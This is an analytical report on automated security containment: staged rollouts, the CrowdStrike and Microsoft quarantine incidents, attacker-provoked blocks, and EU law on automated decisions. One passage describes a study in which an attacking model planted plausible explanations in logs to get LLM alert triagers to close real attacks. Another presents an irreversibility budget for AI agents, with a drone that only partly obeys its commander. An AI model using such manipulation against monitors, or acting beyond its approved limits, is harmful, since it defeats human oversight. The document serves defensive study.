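Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes to a small part of the network first instead of everywhere at once. A new system monitors whether traffic there stays healthy and automatically reverses the change if it doesn't. If a server receives a feature file it can't read, it keeps using the previous one. If it has no previous file, it lets visitors through without a score. Some bots then get in, which most customers would prefer to an outage, though a site under attack might not.

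A staged rollout delays every update, including the ones that would stop a new attack. Cloudflare limits this delay by updating its least critical services first and most often. It deployed one system more than 50 times in a week this way, so gradual release need not be slow. However, the change of method carries its own risks. Cloudflare (2026) traced an outage on 20 February 2026 to a change, made under the same safety programme, that automated a task staff had done by hand.

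Errors of judgement are harder to spot in the first stage than crashes. Suppose a new model wrongly flags 0.62% of harmless files instead of 0.1%, and the first group of laptops checks 200 harmless files before the rollout continues. Those checks would produce an average of 1.2 false alarms instead of 0.2, with a 29% chance of producing none. A vendor would have to wait for several thousand files to be reasonably sure of measuring the new rate. It could shorten the wait by running the old and new models on the same files and examining only the files on which they disagree.

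### Computers that staff could not reach

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 is the best-known example of a security product disabling the machines it protects. CrowdStrike sent out a faulty content update, a file that specifies which behaviour its software should look for. The software crashed when it read the file, and because it runs deep inside Windows, the whole computer crashed too. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines.

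This case is relevant because vendors also send new models and detection rules to every customer, often several times a day. It was not a wrongful action, since no learned component had judged anything malicious.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others could not stay on long enough to download a replacement. Technicians had to start them in a repair mode and delete the file by hand. If a computer's disk was encrypted, they also needed its recovery key. Large organisations took days to finish. Cloudflare's staff faced a similar fault, an unreadable file on many machines, but could replace it remotely because the machines were still reachable.

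Endpoint software therefore needs a recovery path that works when its main program doesn't. For example, a small separate program could count failed starts and load the last working file after two failures. The people who repair a system also need access that doesn't depend on it. Cloudflare's customers lacked this during the November outage, because the login page for their control panel used a Cloudflare service that had failed. From 11:30 to 13:10, most customers who weren't already logged in couldn't log in. A shop owner who realised the bot rule was turning away customers may have been unable to switch it off. After the main repair, so many people tried to log in that the control panel slowed down again for almost an hour.

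Cloudflare's own engineers had the same problem because they protect their tools with the company's products. The company has now built backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in April 2026. A backup route needs strong authentication and close monitoring, but a company without one may be unable to carry out a repair it already knows how to make.

### Mail quarantined by mistake

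Learned components have also misjudged many cases at once. For two days in April 2025, a machine-learning model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, marked legitimate messages as spam, particularly those with links to Adobe. According to a Microsoft notice quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*, this happened because the messages resembled ones used in spam attacks. Microsoft corrected the error by reprocessing the affected links.

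Around the same time, Microsoft's Defender XDR wrongly flagged links to documents in Adobe's cloud as malicious. Some recipients submitted the links to ANY.RUN, a service that opens suspicious files in an isolated environment and reports what they do. ANY.RUN found that its users had uploaded over a thousand files containing sensitive data from hundreds of companies, and the IT blog BornCity gives a figure of more than 1,700. ANY.RUN made the analyses private to stop the leak. Microsoft could correct its verdict on the links, but that could not undo the disclosure of any confidential documents that strangers had already read.

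On 25 April, the day after the Adobe spam error ended, a machine-learning model in Exchange Online began quarantining legitimate mail from Gmail. According to BornCity's *Exchange Online*, Microsoft had reverted to an earlier version of the model by 1 May, which stopped the new errors. The official incident title, listed in Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status (5 degradations at 2025-05-01 09:15)* (2025), refers only to "some users", so the number of lost or delayed messages is unclear.

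The errors were hard to recognise because they were inconsistent. *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish* (janakkhadka, 2025), a post on Microsoft's support forum, described messages that the filter delivered to one recipient but quarantined for another. An administrator who sent a test message could have seen it arrive and concluded that the filter was working. According to the post's title, the filter had labelled the legitimate mail "high confidence" phishing, the kind of verdict a company would be most willing to act on automatically.

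Restoring an old model doesn't release the messages that the faulty one already quarantined. IsDown's *Some users' legitimate email messages may be marked as phishing and quarantined* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's updates on a later incident, which show how long releasing quarantined mail can take. On 5 February 2026, an updated rule for spotting phishing links, rather than a learned model, began to quarantine legitimate mail.

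Microsoft put the wrongly flagged links on an allow list the same day and soon began to release messages. On 7 February, while the release was under way, some customers reported that the filter was quarantining more of their mail. Two days later, staff found a fault in the process of unblocking links and had to fix it before they could release the remaining messages. Microsoft did not confirm until 12 February that the filter had stopped wrongly quarantining new messages. It released most of the quarantined messages that were left gradually and reviewed a small remainder more carefully. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026) declared the incident over on the afternoon of 12 February, seven and a half days after it began.

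At this scale, Microsoft first had to stop the filter from making new errors, and probably also had to avoid releasing real phishing messages with the legitimate ones. Microsoft might have found the problem while few messages needed releasing if it had tried the new rule on a small share of mailboxes.

Some mass errors are much easier to reverse. In spring 2026 an update to Microsoft's Defender antivirus software flagged two root certificates from the company DigiCert as malware and removed them. Windows uses such certificates to check that websites and programs are genuine. According to iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026), a later update put them back, and Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, told customers they only needed to install it. Microsoft could fix the error with another update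 because the computers still worked and Defender had quarantined the certificates instead of destroying them.

Defender had handled an earlier error less carefully. Microsoft's *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (2023) describes a faulty rule that deleted the shortcuts people use to open their programs, so correcting the rule alone did not restore the shortcuts.

Even the certificate error had some lasting effects. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Defender Flags DigiCert Certificates as Malware* reports that some organisations believed the alerts and responded as if to a real infection, which disrupted their work unnecessarily.

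### Errors that attackers provoke

An attacker who knows that a system automatically blocks suspicious parties can try to make an innocent party look suspicious. If this works, the defender's own software cuts off the victim, and the attacker achieves a denial of service without overwhelming any system.

To provoke an error, an attacker needs some influence over the evidence the system uses. Some network traffic carries a sender's address that nobody verifies, so an attacker can make it appear to come from someone else. Anyone can repeatedly fail to log in to another person's account. An attacker can also misbehave from an address that many honest people share, or place suspicious-looking content where a legitimate system will handle it. If a detector learns from recent traffic or users' reports, misleading traffic or false reports may gradually change what it treats as malicious.

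In such cases the detector may correctly detect an attack but misidentify the attacker. In the break-even calculation, *p* must therefore be the probability that the action will hit the attacker, which can be much lower than the probability that there is an attack.

Past accuracy is a poor guide to that probability. Suppose a system blocked 100 addresses last month and 95 of them belonged to attackers. This month the same number of attackers appear, but one of them also impersonates 400 customers. The system blocks 500 addresses, of which only 19% belong to attackers. Accuracy fell even though the model did not change, because the attacker produced more of the evidence it was trained to act on.

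Canale tested how easily an attacker can influence a language model that sorts security alerts. Here the attacker wanted the opposite error, in which the model closes a real attack as harmless. An attacking model wrote text into parts of the log that an intruder would normally control, saw the verdict, and tried again if it failed. Direct commands to the sorting model almost never worked, but plausible explanations for the activity worked much better because the model could not check whether they were true.

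| Model sorting the alerts | Attacks closed after one attempt | After repeated attempts | After repeated attempts, with fixed limits on closing alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 22% | 56% (up to eight attempts) | 30% |
| Gemini 4 | 17% | 17% (up to four attempts) | 8% |

These percentages leave out attacks whose alerts the models had already closed without persuasion. In the complete system, the attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. It persuaded Gemini 4 to close two alerts, but each attack had also raised an alert that the attacker couldn't influence.

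The experiments didn't test whether invented evidence could make a model contain an innocent party. It seems plausible that it could, since the language models in OpenSec often contained harmless targets while responding to a real attack. An attacker might also get better feedback than in Canale's test of closed alerts, because anyone can check whether a shop's website has stopped responding, while intruders in practice rarely see a security team's verdicts.

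The simplest defence is to act only on evidence that the attacker can't easily forge. A system can ignore the claimed source address of a message until the sender has completed a connection, which is difficult with a false address. It can also choose an action that an innocent party can tolerate. If somebody fails to log in to an account 50 times, the system can slow down or challenge further attempts from that source instead of locking the account, so the owner can still log in from elsewhere.

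A list of protected assets limits the damage when these measures fail. The company names the machines and outside parties that the software may not cut off without approval, such as its payment provider, the servers that look up internet addresses, and the computers its security staff use to reverse mistakes. However, if an intruder takes over one of those machines, the software can't cut it off without approval either. The software should therefore still be able to take narrower steps there, such as ending a single session, and should alert a person immediately.

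Attackers can also exploit the remedies for accidental errors. If a server lets traffic through whenever its detector fails, an attacker can switch off the protection by crashing the detector. If a company caps automatic isolations at 50 an hour, an attacker can provoke 50 false ones and then start the real attack. The company could keep separate caps for different kinds of evidence, so that forged traffic from outside can't use up the isolations meant for signs of ransomware on an employee's computer. It could also alert on-call staff immediately when a cap is reached, because either the software is making a mass error or an attack is spreading.

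## How automatic security actions compare with other automated decisions

Automatic containment is easier to undo than a missile launch, because an administrator can lift a wrongful block. Supporters sometimes argue that this also makes it less risky than many other decisions that software makes alone. But some of those decisions can be reversed too and have still ruined people's lives, as when government software wrongly took away benefits that could later be repaid.

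### Eight decisions compared

The times in this table are rough estimates, except where the text below gives a documented case.

| Decision | Time available | How people notice an error | Who can undo it | Time to undo | What remains, and who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a connection | Under a second to minutes | Visitor sees an error page | The website's staff | Minutes after somebody reports it | A lost visit or order (visitor and website) |
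| Filter an email | Seconds | Often only when a reply fails to come | Recipient's administrator | Minutes for one message, days for a mass error | A missed deadline (sender and recipient) |
| Decline a card payment | Seconds | Customer sees it at the till | Bank, after the customer confirms | Minutes | A missed purchase (customer and shop) |
| Suspend a user's account | Minutes to hours | User can't log in | The service's staff | Seconds to carry out, possibly weeks to obtain | Lost income, contacts and reputation (user) |
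| Refuse credit or benefits | Days or weeks | Applicant gets a letter, often without the real cause | Lender or agency, or a court | Weeks to years | Debt, distress or a lost home (applicant) |
| Brake in an emergency | A second or two | Driver feels it | Driver, in many cars | Seconds, unless there is a crash | Injuries (people in the car and behind it) |
| Isolate a clinical or industrial server | Minutes to hours | Staff lose access to records or controls | The organisation's security staff | Minutes for the connection, days for the service | Delayed treatment or halted supply (patients and the public) |
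| Release a weapon | Seconds to minutes | After the impact, if at all | Nobody | Never | Deaths (the people hit and their families) |

Some wrongly blocked connections and declined card payments can be corrected quickly. Cloudflare's customers can change a faulty rule within two minutes once they have found it. A bank that suspects fraud can text the cardholder, who confirms the purchase and tries again. EU payments law also requires the bank to notify the customer of a refusal by the end of the next business day and explain how to correct any factual mistake that led to it.

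The cardholder may also have a second card, which can reduce the harm as much as a quick reversal does. Such substitutes are often missing in network security, where few employees have a second work account, for example.

An administrator can release one quarantined email in minutes, but Microsoft needed seven and a half days to resolve its mass quarantine of legitimate mail in February 2026.

### Easy to undo, hard to appeal

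Restoring a suspended account takes one command, but the user has to persuade someone to run it. In July 2025 BBC News reported on people whom Instagram had wrongly accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. They lost years of messages and photographs, and one lost income. Instagram restored their accounts after the BBC contacted its owner, Meta. Meta uses both software and people to enforce its rules, so some of these errors may not have been automated, but users have the same difficulty appealing either kind.

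Safin and Balta separate actions that are easy to roll back, such as adding a draft note to a case file, from actions that need a formal cancellation or appeal to reverse, such as submitting the finished filing. An account suspension can be both, because the company's staff can easily roll it back but the user has to appeal.

When an automated decision is wrong, the wait for an appeal can cause nearly all the harm. Suppose a delivery app wrongly suspends a courier who earns $150 a day. If the app's staff correct the mistake within an hour, the courier loses perhaps $20. If they take a month to read the appeal, the courier loses about $3,300 over 22 working days, even though the same command restores the account in both cases.

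From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's nationwide "Robodebt" scheme used software to compare the earnings benefit claimants reported each fortnight with an average calculated from their annual income. The comparison produced false debts for people whose earnings varied during the year, and claimants had to find old payslips to disprove them. The software used a fixed formula rather than a learned component.

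The government later refunded more than A$700 million, which reversed the error in accounting terms. But families told a royal commission that the debts had contributed to suicides, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. These decisions didn't have to be made within minutes, so officials had ample time to check each debt before demanding payment. This makes Robodebt harder to excuse than a wrongly blocked connection, even though the money could be refunded.

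Shi and DiFranzo suggest that affected outsiders may need to know only which action involved them, what authority the operator claimed for it, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected. Many security products provide less information than this. Cloudflare's standard block page shows an identifier for the blocked request and a suggestion to contact the website's owner, but the visitor may have to look for the owner's address on the website that blocked them.

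The EU's Digital Services Act requires larger online platforms to give reasons for suspending an account and to let the user complain free of charge for at least six months. The platform may not decide those complaints by automated means alone. An employee whom Microsoft Defender locks out has none of these rights under the Act, because an employer's network isn't an online platform. The employee may still get help sooner than a platform's user would, by asking the IT department in person.

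### Irreversible actions without approval

Emergency braking shows that an action can be impossible to undo and still be a good candidate for automation. If a car brakes hard for no reason and the car behind hits it, releasing the brake doesn't undo the collision. In 2022 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Honda cars after drivers complained of sudden braking with nothing in the way. Some complaints described collisions with injuries.

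NHTSA still decided in 2024 to require automatic emergency braking in new cars, and estimated that this would save at least 360 lives a year. Waiting for approval would defeat the purpose, since the system acts when the driver hasn't braked in time. In the break-even rule, *H* is high, but so are *G* and *p*.

Designers of security software could make the same argument about ransomware on a critical server, but their evidence is usually worse. A car's sensors measure the distance to a physical object, and other drivers rarely try to trick them. NHTSA's rule includes tests for false braking, in which a car must drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking sharply. A company that buys automatic containment has to rely largely on the vendor's own error rates, which come from other customers' networks.

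Weapons are the clearest case for caution, although human approval does not prevent every error there either. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile, and the battery's crew fired on the basis of that classification. British investigators found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The soldiers had little time to question the classification and little independent evidence against which to check it, much like an analyst who has 29 seconds to review each proposed block.

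### Security actions that belong near the bottom of the table

Cutting off a clinical system can do harm that no administrator can reverse. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals in London. A year later, King's College Hospital said a patient had died during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result was one contributing factor.

An attack caused that delay, but the patient would have been no better off if the hospital's own security software had disconnected the laboratory by mistake. The case also shows the danger of waiting too long, because an attack that nobody stops can disable the same service. Requiring approval therefore isn't enough to make the hospital's decision safe. The hospital needs a response that stops the intruder and keeps laboratory results available, such as blocking the suspicious account while leaving the server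 connected.

Containment can cause harm in industry too. In May 2021 the American company Colonial Pipeline found ransomware on its business computers and shut down its main fuel pipeline as a precaution. The pipeline stayed closed for about five days, and petrol stations across the south-eastern United States ran short of fuel. People made that decision, and they may have been right, since they didn't know how far the intruders had got. But software that made the same decision after a false alarm would cause the same shortages, and reopening the pipeline would not undo the disruption to drivers.

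An isolated laptop therefore belongs beside the declined card payment, while an isolated blood laboratory can be closer to the weapon.

### A budget for irreversible actions

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, applies the idea of reversibility to military AI agents. The concern is that an agent could take many small steps, each with permission, that together commit its operators to something they can't take back. Sahoo proposes an *irreversibility budget* to catch this. Each action *a* gets a score ι(*a*) from 0 to 1 for how irreversible it is, and the system adds up the scores:

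*I*(*t*) = ι(*a*₁) + ι(*a*₂) + … + ι(*a*ₜ)

A commander sets the limit in advance. When the total reaches the limit, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue. The agent must also show people its planned actions and how much of the budget they would use.

Sahoo illustrates the scheme with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. Each drone has a budget of 5, and the group has a budget of 25. The group budget is the tighter limit because it allows an average of only about 3.1 per drone.

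After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds the drones false sensor data about a valuable target. The commander tells them to ignore it, but one drone moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the supposed target. By then the mission's budget reading has fallen to 71%, because repositioning and sending data count as partly irreversible. The system restricts all the drones to reversible actions and freezes their budgets until the commander resets that drone's beliefs about the target.

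The system takes the lowest of six measures of human control and allows only reversible actions when that value falls below 0.6. One of the six is the share of the budget left, but in the scenario a different measure was lowest and triggered the restriction. It measured how far the drones' beliefs differed from the commander's.

Limiting the sum of scores is a poor way to prevent a single terrible action. No action can score more than 1, so under the budget rule alone, a drone with a limit of 5 could take five completely irreversible actions before it had to pause. The 0.6 rule would stop it after two or three. Even one strike on the wrong target would be too many, so an agent would also need a list of actions that always require approval. The scores also don't account for an action's scope or the chance that it is a mistake. Sahoo has not tested the scheme in the field.

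The budget would suit network defence better, because the harm from containment often adds up over many actions. A hospital could give its defender a budget of 1 each night and count each isolated office laptop as 0.02. The defender could then isolate 50 laptops before calling somebody. Isolating a clinical server would always need approval, however much of the budget remained. This resembles Silva's limit on restorations, but it gives more weight to actions that leave more harm behind.

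Sahoo also has a rule for drones that lose human supervision. Each drone regularly sends its operators a summary of what it is doing. If nobody confirms one, the drone may take only reversible actions until contact resumes. A company with no night staff could apply the same rule to its network, limiting the automated defender to reversible actions when nobody is there to correct it.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

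Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Bird & Bird's *The Data Omnibus* notes that such decisions are still lawful when necessary for a contract. The other exceptions are explicit consent and authorisation by law. The GDPR's preamble mentions the security and reliability of a service as one purpose for which a law may authorise such decisions.

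Most automatic blocks probably fall outside Article 22 because their effects are too small. Having to reload a page is not comparable to being refused a loan. Suspending a bank customer's account for two weeks could well fall within it, and so could locking a freelancer out of an account they need for work. If a supervisor can veto an action but nobody is on duty to do so, the decision is still solely automated in practice.

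A security vendor might also come under Article 22 for verdicts that its customers act on. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores but doesn't grant loans. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud-detection company could be making the decision when online shops suspend nearly every customer it flags.

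When an organisation relies on a contract or consent for an automated decision, the affected person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. The organisation normally has up to a month to respond. That may be adequate for a refused loan, but it is too slow for someone locked out of an account they need to catch a flight that evening.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this would abandon the current prohibition with limited exceptions. The change would matter less for network defence than for lending, because a company fighting a 35-second flood can already show that human review is impractical, while a bank with a week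 to consider a loan can't.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, seems to have resisted the change. In March, EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council's draft compromise appeared to have removed it. Governments were still working on a revised text in May (Council of the European Union, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026). In June, Barczentewicz complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that the Council was cutting back the legal changes and leaving more to explanatory passages and regulators.

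### Cybersecurity under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, their makers must design them so that people can understand each system's limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't require a person to approve each action. A security system that isolates machines by itself could comply if trained staff can monitor it and intervene effectively.

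These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It left Article 14 unchanged. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly after that date. A security vendor may ship a new model every week, and it is unclear when such updates would together count as a significant change.

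Annex III of the EU AI Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes assessments of creditworthiness and of eligibility for public benefits, but it exempts software that detects financial fraud. It also covers "safety components" of critical infrastructure such as electricity grids, though the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The Act therefore puts its heaviest duties on slow decisions about credit and benefits, and mostly exempts fast defensive ones. It doesn't apply to purely military systems.

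McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* summarises the infrastructure examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Software that looks for anomalies in the operation of a power grid, such as in its load distribution, is high-risk, but software that monitors the grid's networks for cyberattacks is not. This distinction makes sense when the security software only raises alerts, but much less sense when it can disconnect a control computer, because a mistaken disconnection could also disrupt the power supply.

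Under the different rule for regulated products, a component can count as a safety component either because its purpose is to protect people or property or because its failure would endanger them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the second reason covers systems that seem unrelated to safety. The European Commission states that cybersecurity components can qualify for the second reason, and that the exclusion in the preamble applies only to critical infrastructure. It counts false positives as failures, but purely financial loss, inconvenience and minor interruptions don't count as danger.

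A hospital scanner might contain a learned component that blocks suspicious network traffic, and a false positive could stop the scanner during a procedure. The component would probably be high-risk if the scanner needs an outside safety assessment before sale. The hospital's general security software could put the patient in the same danger by cutting off the scanner. But that software would probably escape the high-risk rules, because it isn't part of the medical device and hospitals aren't on Annex III's list of critical infrastructure.

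The July amendment may have narrowed the exclusion for infrastructure. The new Article 6(1b) provides that AI systems "shall qualify as safety components" if their failure would endanger health and safety, and it makes no exception for cybersecurity. A preamble can help to interpret a law but can't override its articles. One could therefore argue that a security system able to cut power to a hospital district is a safety component of the grid. The Commission's draft guidelines don't settle the question, because they were published in May, before the amendment.

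### Whether the law should turn on reversibility

The test in Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a person took part in the decision and how serious its effects are. The AI Act's test depends on what a system is for and what its failure would endanger. Neither depends mainly on whether people can undo the decision, though reversibility has some indirect influence under the GDPR because European data-protection authorities treat a "prolonged or permanent" effect as one sign of seriousness.

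Reversibility appears in Article 7 of the AI Act, which governs additions to Annex III. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the Commission may add uses only within the areas already listed. Under the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission must consider how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, and whether existing law offers effective redress other than damages. Under the same text, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible. If wrongly isolating a server delayed a patient's treatment, the vendor therefore couldn't defend the action by pointing out that staff reconnected the server within minutes.

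There is a good case for giving reversibility a larger role. It would direct attention to software that can disconnect a hospital laboratory, whether or not its maker labels it as cybersecurity. If a company could act without approval only when its actions were easy to undo, it would also have reason to quarantine files instead of deleting them and to test its release procedures. Companies could still block traffic floods and isolate laptops in seconds.

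The main objection to a rule based on reversibility is that companies would classify their own actions and would have an incentive to call them reversible. Such labels are unreliable even without that incentive, as Sufi's review of software tools showed. The rule could also excuse schemes like Robodebt, since a government can refund money. And it could forbid useful actions for no benefit, such as dropping a network packet, which cannot be undone but almost never matters.

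Human involvement may also be valuable in itself. Safin and Balta cite research in which people saw decisions as less fair when officials delegated them entirely to AI than when a person took part. A claimant could reasonably want someone to listen before a benefit stops, even if the agency would correct a mistake the next day.

Legislators could avoid some of these problems by regulating how long a wrongful action affects someone, including the wait for an appeal. For example, a law could let software suspend a customer's account without review only for as long as the company takes to answer an urgent appeal. A company that answers within an hour could suspend the account for an hour, and a person would have to approve any extension. This would give companies a reason to staff their appeals desks, but it would be expensive for small firms and would let some intruders back in when nobody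 was available to extend a justified suspension. The rule would not protect patients, who may be harmed before anybody can appeal, so clinical systems would still need separate limits.
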